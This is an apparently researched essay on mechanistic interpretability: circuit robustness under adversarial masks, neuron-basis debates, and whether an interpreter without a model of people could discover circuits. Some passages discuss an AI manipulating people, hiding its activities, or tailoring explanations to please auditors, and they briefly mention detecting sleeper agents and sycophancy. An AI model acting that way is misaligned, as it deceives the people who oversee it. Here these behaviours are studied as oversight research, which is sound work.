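Circuit studies usually treat an attention head as one unit, but few of the parts that Bushnaq and colleagues found in attention layers fit inside one head. In the second layer, where they focused, one head places about 60% of its attention on the previous token and would normally be called the previous-token head. But most of the behaviour comes from one query part and one key part that each span several heads. When the researchers removed the query part, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in every head that had paid much attention to them.

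The same query part works with another key part, which is active on punctuation, brackets and line breaks. Together they direct attention to recent boundaries in the text, over short distances in some heads and long ones in others. So one head can take part in several behaviours, and it can share a behaviour with other heads.

A more specialised interaction detects phrases such as "it is" and "there seems". A query part responds to verbs like "is" and "seems", and two key parts respond to words like "it" and "there". The detector is crude and sometimes connects a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

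Bushnaq and colleagues looked for these interactions in the QK matrix. When the query and key matrices are written as sums of parts, a head's attention score is a sum over pairs of parts, and each pair's potential strength depends almost entirely on the weights. Better units make it more useful to read the weights directly, but finding those units required a lot of text.

### Six parts or 150?

Bushnaq and colleagues kept the parts fixed and searched again for the ones a particular prediction needs. They did this for "The princess lost", where the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586, and "The prince lost", where it gives "his" a probability of 0.512. For each prompt, they pruned the parts in two ways, once using only the importance values as masks and once also using random and adversarial masks. They then measured the probability of the pronoun with the removed parts turned off, set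 at random, or set by an adversary.

| Prediction and pruning method | Parts kept | Others off | Others random | Others adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "her", without an adversary | 6 | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |
| "her", with an adversary | 150 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |
| "his", with an adversary | 160 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.383 |

The six-part graph is simple to follow, and a researcher could easily mistake it for the whole explanation. Four parts carry information about gender from "princess" to the next position, and the other two respond to the verb "lost" and make a pronoun more likely. Removing the last part of the gender pathway from the full model changes the model's top prediction to "his". The six parts also produce "her" when "lady" replaces "princess".

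The six parts can produce "her" when everything else is off, but the adversarial result shows that they cannot maintain that prediction against interference from the rest of the model. According to Bushnaq and colleagues, they fail to suppress pathways that favour other words. The larger graph does better, but nobody has explained all 150 parts, and it still misses something, since an adversary with only four search steps reduces the probability of "her" to 0.443.

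For "his", the corresponding six parts include a pathway that is active in both male and female contexts, though more often in male ones. When the researchers ran the princess prompt with only those six parts, the model predicted "his". They infer that the model may default to male pronouns unless something contradicts them. A comparison between two gendered prompts might not have revealed this default.

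### What the pronoun case means for mask-based search

Edge Pruning and similar methods learn which components to keep, then test the result with everything else ablated at once. They don't test whether the circuit would still work if some of the omitted components were partly active. Bushnaq and colleagues think that this problem affects much of the research on finding subnetworks, and that such circuits look simpler than the actual computation.

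A collapse under adversarial masks isn't conclusive by itself, because the adversary can combine small amounts of noise from parts that normally do nothing. Bushnaq and colleagues agree that requiring complete robustness would be too strict, but they don't know how much robustness is enough.

The second case study provides evidence that doesn't depend on an adversary. After "< u , v", the model gives ">" a probability of 0.547. The adversarially pruned graph has 158 parts, many specialised for closing brackets and other delimiters. Second-layer attention brings information about the opening bracket to "v", and third-layer attention uses some of that information to search for the bracket again.

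When the researchers removed the graph's second-layer attention outputs at "v" from the full model, the probability of ">" fell from 0.547 to 0.015. When they turned off everything outside the graph and removed the same outputs, the probability stayed at about 1. An ordinary mask-based search could therefore discard these outputs even though the full model depends on them.

Two earlier findings about the IOI circuit fit this pattern. Miller and colleagues found that the circuit could score well over 100% on faithfulness, much as the six parts give "her" a higher probability than the full model does. Wang and colleagues found sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model very differently. But nobody has shown that Edge Pruning's circuits fail as badly as the six-part graph. Edge Pruning replaces activations with those from a similar prompt, which leaves much of the normal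 computation in place, whereas VPD reduces parts of the weights towards zero. Testing Edge Pruning's circuits with adversarially chosen mixtures of clean and corrupted activations would help settle the question.

### Where choices return

VPD needs no task, list of answers or corrupted prompts to find its parts. It does need text, because a part is important only in relation to particular inputs. If a mechanism never matters in the training text, nothing in the method favors isolating it. In an extreme case, Christensen and Smith decomposed GPT-2 small on just two sentences, one about Kobe Bryant and basketball and one about Tiger Woods and golf. They found 96 active parts, which would have been different with other sentences, and removing a few of them made the correct sport much less likely.

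People also decide how heavily to penalise parts for being important or frequently used. Bushnaq and colleagues are not confident that their penalties are the best ones. Nobody chooses a corrupted prompt, but the method still compares each part with zero, which can be a poor replacement value. In the bracket case, removing one attention part in the last layer destroyed the prediction, probably because that part sets the typical size of the activations rather than doing anything specific to brackets.

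To build each circuit graph, the researcher then makes most of the choices that define a task. They pick a prompt, a position and a target token, and the pruning rewards a high probability for that token. This may be why both robust pronoun graphs give the target token a probability of 1.000, while the full model gives it only slightly more than 50%. Pruning to match the full model's probabilities might keep different parts of the model.

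If the parts were robust enough, these choices would matter less. Researchers could combine the parts needed for one prompt with those needed for another, and the combined set should still work on both. Repeating this for many prompts could build up a description of the whole model. Bushnaq and colleagues propose this but have not done it. Their current procedure also groups only parts that are important at the same token position. Induction depends on parts at different positions, so the procedure could fail to group them even if VPD finds them all.

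### Are neurons the natural parts after all?

Parameter decomposition would be less necessary if the model's own neurons were already good units, and several studies from 2026 suggest that many are. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* found that earlier comparisons disadvantaged neurons by measuring an MLP layer's output, which already mixes the neurons' contributions. Measuring the neurons directly gave circuits about 100 times smaller. With RelP scores, about 200 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness on subject–verb agreement. The researchers still chose the task and the pair of verbs to compare.

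In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the main evidence for superposition. Early work on an image model found a neuron that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and hardly any neurons in the last layer made sense. Cammarata attributes this mostly to flaws in the architecture and to weak tools. With later architectural improvements, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in an open language model have one main job when positive and negative activations are counted separately.

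*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, November 2026) examines what neurons add to the output as well as what activates them. In about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active both for the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for the writer of the fourth Gospel. These inputs have little in common, but the neuron adds "John" in both cases. Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, though most of these represent related concepts.

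Neurons can be readable even when the circuits built from them are large. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) describes neurons as sparse, meaning that only a few matter on each token. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) points out that the paper's sparsity figures come from one model, and reports measurements of 23 models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed to keep the loss nearly unchanged fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed per token rose about twentyfold.

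The case for neurons also applies only to MLP layers, so it is compatible with the evidence that attention behaviours extend over several heads. The best units may therefore differ between the two kinds of layer. Even if we knew the units, which of them belong to one circuit would still depend on the inputs considered. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a LessWrong post by testingthewaters (2026), raises the same issue in response to the work on neurons.

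## Could an interpreter that has no model of people do this work?

In nearly all the work so far, a person or a language model trained on human writing chose the inputs, interpreted the results, or both. In a 2019 post, Kumar and Garrabrant gave reasons to want AI systems that have no model of people. They were writing about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work, and did not discuss circuits, but much of their argument also applies to circuit discovery.

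### The hazards of modelling people

Kumar and Garrabrant's first concern is auditing. They imagine an AGI that designs a transit system for a new city. Its builders run it on invented city data, and people inspect the designs. If the system knows about transport but not about people's judgement, a design that looks good probably is good. But if it also models what people approve of, the design may look good because the system fitted it to the inspectors. They compare this to preparing for a test by studying past tests instead of the material.

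They list several other hazards:

- A bug could reverse the system's objective, which would be worse if that objective referred to what people want than if it concerned puzzles.
- A system with a good psychological model could use it to manipulate people or hide its activities.
- If the system cares about people's values, others could gain leverage over it by threatening those values.
- A detailed model of a person might itself be able to suffer.
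- Modelling people, who pursue goals, might produce parts that pursue goals of their own, though they think this adds only a little risk.

For an interpreter, auditing matters most, because it produces explanations and people tend to trust explanations that make sense to them. The six-part account of why a model writes "her" after "The princess lost" is easy to follow, yet it fails when the rest of the model interferes. An interpreter rewarded in training for pleasing its readers would tend to produce accounts like that one, but it would be less able to do so if it knew little about them. This conclusion rests on reasoning rather than experiment.

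### Replies to the proposal

One reader replied that systems without human models would lose too much usefulness. The reader argued that every piece of information about what people want narrows the range of things an AI might do. A system needs a lot of this information to do much that people want, and a system that has it understands people well, whether or not anyone gave it an explicit human model. Avoiding human models would then help only in unusual circumstances, such as when one developer is so far ahead that it can accept a less useful system. Kumar and Garrabrant had conceded part of this, writing that it is not obvious how to put a system without human models to good use.

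Another reader argued that any practical ontology, or set of categories for dividing up the world, is implicitly human, with the possible exception of quantum field theory. For example, even a seemingly neutral measure of an AI's side effects requires somebody to decide which differences between two states of the world count, and people usually decide this by what they value.

A third participant answered that the aim is to avoid particular hazards, not to be independent of people for its own sake, so a definition of "human-independent" that permits only fundamental physics is the wrong one. The critic still saw an unavoidable trade-off, and warned that reducing the total amount of human modelling could make the rest harder to detect.

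The third participant's answer works well for circuit discovery. An interpreter that uses the category "closing bracket" is using a human convention, but this doesn't help it predict what its readers will believe. The objection about usefulness is also weaker here, because finding an induction head doesn't require knowing what people want. The objection is stronger when someone has to decide which circuits are worth finding.

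### An interpreter trained on science, mathematics and code

An interpreter trained only on science, mathematics and code would know statistics, programming languages and how transformers work. It would also learn something about people, because code contains programmers' comments and science includes psychology and medicine. Even papers about circuits contain many example sentences about people, such as John giving Mary a drink. Kumar and Garrabrant note that abstract puzzles also contain information about whoever designed them. Filtering could remove much of this, but it would probably leave the interpreter with a weak model of people rather than none.

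The interpreter would have to choose inputs, choose contrasts, explain what a structure does, and check that explanation. The table shows how it might do the first three for increasingly difficult behaviours.

| Job | Induction | Closing brackets | Choosing "his" or "her" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose inputs | Random tokens, repeated | Program code or generated strings | Ordinary text |
| Choose a contrast | The same tokens, shuffled | A different opening bracket | A word swap that changes the pronoun |
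| Say what the structure does | Finds an earlier match and copies the next token | Finds the unclosed bracket and writes its partner | Words on one list favour "her", and words on another favour "his" |

An interpreter that knew only about sequences and code could do all three jobs for induction and brackets. For pronouns, it would need text that people wrote, but it would not need to understand that text. Gradient clustering and susceptibilities already group predictions in ordinary text before anyone names a behaviour, although people chose the text and the filters.

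The contrast for pronouns is harder to pick out. A program could replace each word in a sentence with every other token in the vocabulary, and keep the swaps that shift probability between two outputs and change little else. Replacing "princess" with "prince" should qualify, because it mainly moves probability from "her" to "his". But thousands of other swaps might qualify too, and the interpreter would have no reason to study this one first. It could rank them by how often they affect predictions in ordinary text, but that would favour common patterns over important ones. This part is speculative.

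The interpreter might describe what a simple pronoun circuit does quite well with two lists of words. The word "gender" would also lead a reader to expect "duchess" to behave like "princess". The interpreter would have to test "duchess", but it could test every token in a vocabulary of 50,000. Lists are less useful for sentences like the earlier one about the doctor, the nurse and the apples. The interpreter might trace how information reaches the pronoun without being able to tell whether the model was using the reason for the gift or a stereotype about nurses.

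### Programs extracted without human text

In *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, Thurnherr and Riesen (2024) trained an interpreter without any human text. They generated about 533,000 random programs in RASP, a small language whose operations match those of a transformer, and used Tracr to compile each program into weights. They then trained the interpreter, itself a transformer, to recover the program from the weights. On 1,000 new programs, 73% of its answers did the same thing as the original program, and 26% were identical to it.

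People's knowledge influenced the interpreter only through RASP itself and a few settings, such as how often the random programs used each operation. But compiled weights are much sparser and tidier than trained ones, and the interpreter was about a thousand times larger than the networks it interpreted. Thurnherr and Riesen also found that a person can need several minutes to understand a recovered program of only 5 to 12 lines.

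Two other methods extract programs from networks that were trained in the normal way. In *Opening the AI black box*, Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) studied small recurrent networks, which read a list one item at a time and keep a running state. Their method, MIPS, groups the states into clusters, labels the clusters with bits or whole numbers, and looks for simple formulas that connect them. In a network that adds binary numbers, the states formed four clusters, which two bits can label in 24 ways. MIPS keeps the labelling that gives the shortest Python program. One of the bits was the carry, although MIPS was given no information about carrying. MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks.

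Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) did the same for small transformers in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*. They first translated the whole network into a program. For a four-layer model that finds the most common character in a string, this program had 16,201,616 lines. They then pruned the program and kept the shortest version that gave the model's answer on at least 90% of inputs. For the four-layer model, that version had three lines.

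Their results cover two of the three cases. The method recovered the two steps of induction from a model that copies strings without repeated tokens. It also recovered a four-line program from a model trained on brackets nested at most four deep. The program compares how often each symbol has occurred. The start marker occurs once, so its share of the text equals that of a single bracket. After three opening brackets, the shares are 3/4 for openings and 1/4 for the marker. Another opening is allowed because 3/4 is less than 4 × 1/4. After four openings, the shares are 4/5 and 1/5, and a fifth is not allowed because 4/5 is not less than 4 × 1/5.

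Where a model could handle longer inputs than it had trained on, the method succeeded on all eight algorithmic tasks and 9 of 14 formal languages. It failed on every task and language where no model could. Huang and colleagues chose the tasks themselves and have not tried the method on a language model. They doubt that a whole language model would reduce to a simple program, but think that parts of one might.

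Both methods use description length to choose between accounts. This requires no names, but it requires a language for measuring length, which people design. Induction has a short description in this version of RASP partly because the library has a ready-made operation for matching equal tokens. The methods also have to combine length with a test of accuracy, or the shortest account will leave out most of the mechanism, as the six-part pronoun account does.

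### Predicting the effects of ablation

An account of a circuit implies predictions about what will happen when a researcher removes something, and a program can check these predictions by comparing numbers. For example, it can test whether a circuit contains parts it doesn't need. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, a 2024 paper, turns this and similar questions into statistical tests. Two of the published circuits it examines could lose 20% of their edges with little effect on how well they matched the model.

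These tests cover only the inputs that somebody tries. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) uses a solver, a program that either proves a claim for every input in a stated range or finds a counterexample. One such claim is that each edge in a circuit is necessary, and another is that the circuit always makes the same decision as a short symbolic program. This has worked for small circuits, but attempts to start from discovered circuits failed, so the researchers built circuits that a solver could check. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove narrower statements about attention, for example that a head's most attended positions stay the same under any small disturbance of the input.

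### Causal scrubbing

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) describes a stricter test. The researcher writes the account as a graph that specifies which information each part of the model uses. A program then replaces activations with ones from other inputs wherever the account implies that the swap shouldn't matter. It makes all these replacements together, working back from the output, and measures how much of the model's performance remains.

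Under the textbook account of induction, for instance, an induction head's query depends only on the current token. If this account is right, the program should be able to use an unrelated text to compute everything else that feeds the query without doing any harm.

*Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* reports an experiment on a two-layer model, using text where induction is often useful. Feeding the model's induction heads an unrelated text raised the loss from 0.160 to 0.213. The researchers then restored only the information that the textbook account says the heads use.

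| Account of induction | Share of the 0.053 gap recovered |
|---|---|
| Textbook, tested on the query only | 51% |
| Textbook, tested on the key only | 79% |
| Textbook, tested on the value only | 90% |
| Textbook, all three together | 35% |
| Refined, all three together | 86% |

In the refined account, the heads can match the last three tokens instead of one, and they use information from first-layer heads that attend to copies of the current token. Neither change refers to what a word means, so a program could in principle have found both by trying alternatives, but people found them by studying attention patterns and the results of earlier scrubs.

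Redwood Research also tested a small transformer that judges whether brackets balance. An account with three claims recovered 72% of its performance, but the scrubbed model still had a loss of 1.22. A model that ignored the input and always gave a 26% probability of balance, the overall share of balanced strings, would have a lower loss, about 0.57.

To run a scrubbing test on pronouns, an interpreter would have to specify which inputs the circuit treats as equivalent. A person might say that "princess" and "duchess" are equivalent because both are female. An interpreter without that concept could use its two lists of words, provided it built them from some contexts and tested them on others. If it called two inputs equivalent whenever they produced the same activation, replacing one with the other would change nothing, so the test would be uninformative.

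The human label would have no advantage in this test. Redwood Research says that scrubbing can't distinguish two features that always occur together in the data. If every female word in the dataset also referred to royalty, "female" and "female royalty" would get the same score. The result also depends on how finely the account divides the computation. Scrubbing can tell one sorting algorithm from another only if the account breaks the algorithm into steps, according to a comment on *practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing*.

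In a later review, one of the Redwood Research authors called the method's results on indirect object identification "mediocre" and said that its main contribution was negative results about interpretability. Those negative results led the team to stop working on interpretability. They are a reason for pessimism about existing explanations, most of which people had written, but they also show that a check that doesn't use names can reject an account that experts find plausible.

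### Compact proofs

A proof can cover every possible input. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied transformers with a single attention head that read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. The simplest way to prove such a model's accuracy is to run it on all 64⁴ sequences, about 16.8 million. Someone who understands the mechanism should be able to prove a similar result with much less computation.

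The head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Each increase of 1 in a number multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4. With the numbers 10, 9, 9 and 9, the head should put about 53% of its attention on the 10, just enough to favour it. A proof based on this account takes the worst case for everything the account leaves unexplained, and gives the lowest accuracy the model could have.

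| Proof | Approximate number of calculations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Use the model's division into separate paths | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Also use what each path does | 2²¹ | 70.2% |

The figures are averages over 151 models. The second proof needs about four million times less computation than the first, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points lower. Among proofs of similar length, those based on more faithful accounts gave better guarantees. For this reason, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents compact proofs as a way to grade any mechanistic explanation for both accuracy and simplicity. The only concept a person has to supply is the definition of a correct answer, which for a language model could be the token that actually came next.

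Proofs have not yet worked for a whole language model. Gross and colleagues found that small unexplained errors add up quickly, because a proof must assume that they combine in the worst possible way. In one case, the bound on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, so the guarantee was useless.

Researchers also had to write a new proof strategy for each kind of model and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines how to generate proofs automatically from a crosscoder, which is like a sparse autoencoder but describes several layers with one set of features. In a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, the method gave an informative bound for a single MLP layer but not for the full model.

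### How much does knowing people help?

To test this directly, researchers would train two similar interpreters, one on ordinary text and one without it, and give both the same networks to explain. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison. Some indirect evidence comes from language models, which contain a great deal of information about people.

In *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Kundu (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of small networks and asked what they did. Three were language models, one trained on Python code, one on English, and one on Japanese in Latin letters. Claude received only their middle layers, without the weights that convert characters to vectors and back. In all 15 runs, its answers included the copying head that Kundu had measured, but when asked about the training language it answered "English", which was right for only one of the three models. In 11 of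 21 runs on networks trained to draw simple shapes, it guessed that they had learned handwritten digits.

Claude could find a mechanism without seeing any words, and its expectations about what people usually train networks on misled it. But this doesn't show that an interpreter trained without human text would have done as well. Claude may have relied on published descriptions of attention heads, although an interpreter trained on science could have learned those too.

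Other failures have little to do with people. *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra sometimes treated nonlinear networks as if they were linear, or networks with similar weights as if they behaved the same way. In five groups of tasks where the model failed, programs of 2 to 30 lines passed most instances.

### Can the subject model teach the interpreter about people?

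A language model learns from human writing, so an interpreter that studies it may also learn about people. Even the pronoun circuit contains some information about people, since the model seems to default to "his". A complete account of a large language model would also have to explain how it predicts apologies, arguments and lies. An interpreter that worked all this out would have learned a model of people from the language model.

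Hiding the vocabulary might not prevent this. Claude couldn't tell which language the middle layers came from, but in the earlier study that Kundu was replicating, GPT-6 Astra identified the language from similar layers in all six attempts. But GPT-6 Astra already knew those languages. An interpreter that had never seen Japanese might detect the same statistical patterns without learning anything about the people who speak it.

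Developers could limit the problem by having the interpreter study one component at a time and keep no memory of the others. Some information would still leak, and the risk would depend on what it was. A list of words that make "her" more likely would hardly help an interpreter mislead an auditor, but a detailed account of how the subject model persuades or flatters people could help a great deal. The circuits for persuasion and flattery are also among those that safety researchers most want to understand.

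Finding such circuits may also require human concepts from the start. In another of Kundu's tests, Claude saw the weights of two versions of a model and had to say which one was sycophantic, meaning it tells users what they want to hear. With the vocabulary provided, Claude chose correctly in all six runs. An interpreter with no concept of flattery could report where the two versions differ, but it couldn't identify the sycophantic one.

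An interpreter with no model of people may still be able to recognise some safety-relevant structure. *Interactions between crosscoder features* includes early evidence that features interact unusually strongly in sleeper agents, which are models trained to behave differently when their input contains a trigger. Redwood Research's idea, which remains a proposal, is to compare explanations of why a trusted and an untrusted model act alike and look for signs of deception in the structure of those explanations, without a person having to understand them.

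An interpreter with no model of people could leave the naming of circuits to people. It would supply a set of components, the inputs on which they matter, and the predicted effects of removing them. People would read the examples and decide whether the circuit concerns gender, flattery or nothing of interest. Researchers already name clusters and features in much this way, often with a language model's help. But if a 12-line program takes minutes to understand, thousands of circuits with 150 parts each would take far too long, and people would again need some way to choose which to look at.

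Naming can also bring back the auditing problem. If people reject accounts that seem odd and adjust the interpreter until its accounts seem sensible, they will gradually select for accounts that please them. Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge that this happens even without a human model, but expect the selection pressure to be weaker than in a system that models its judges. Developers could weaken it further by adjusting the interpreter only in response to ablation tests, scrubbing scores and proofs.
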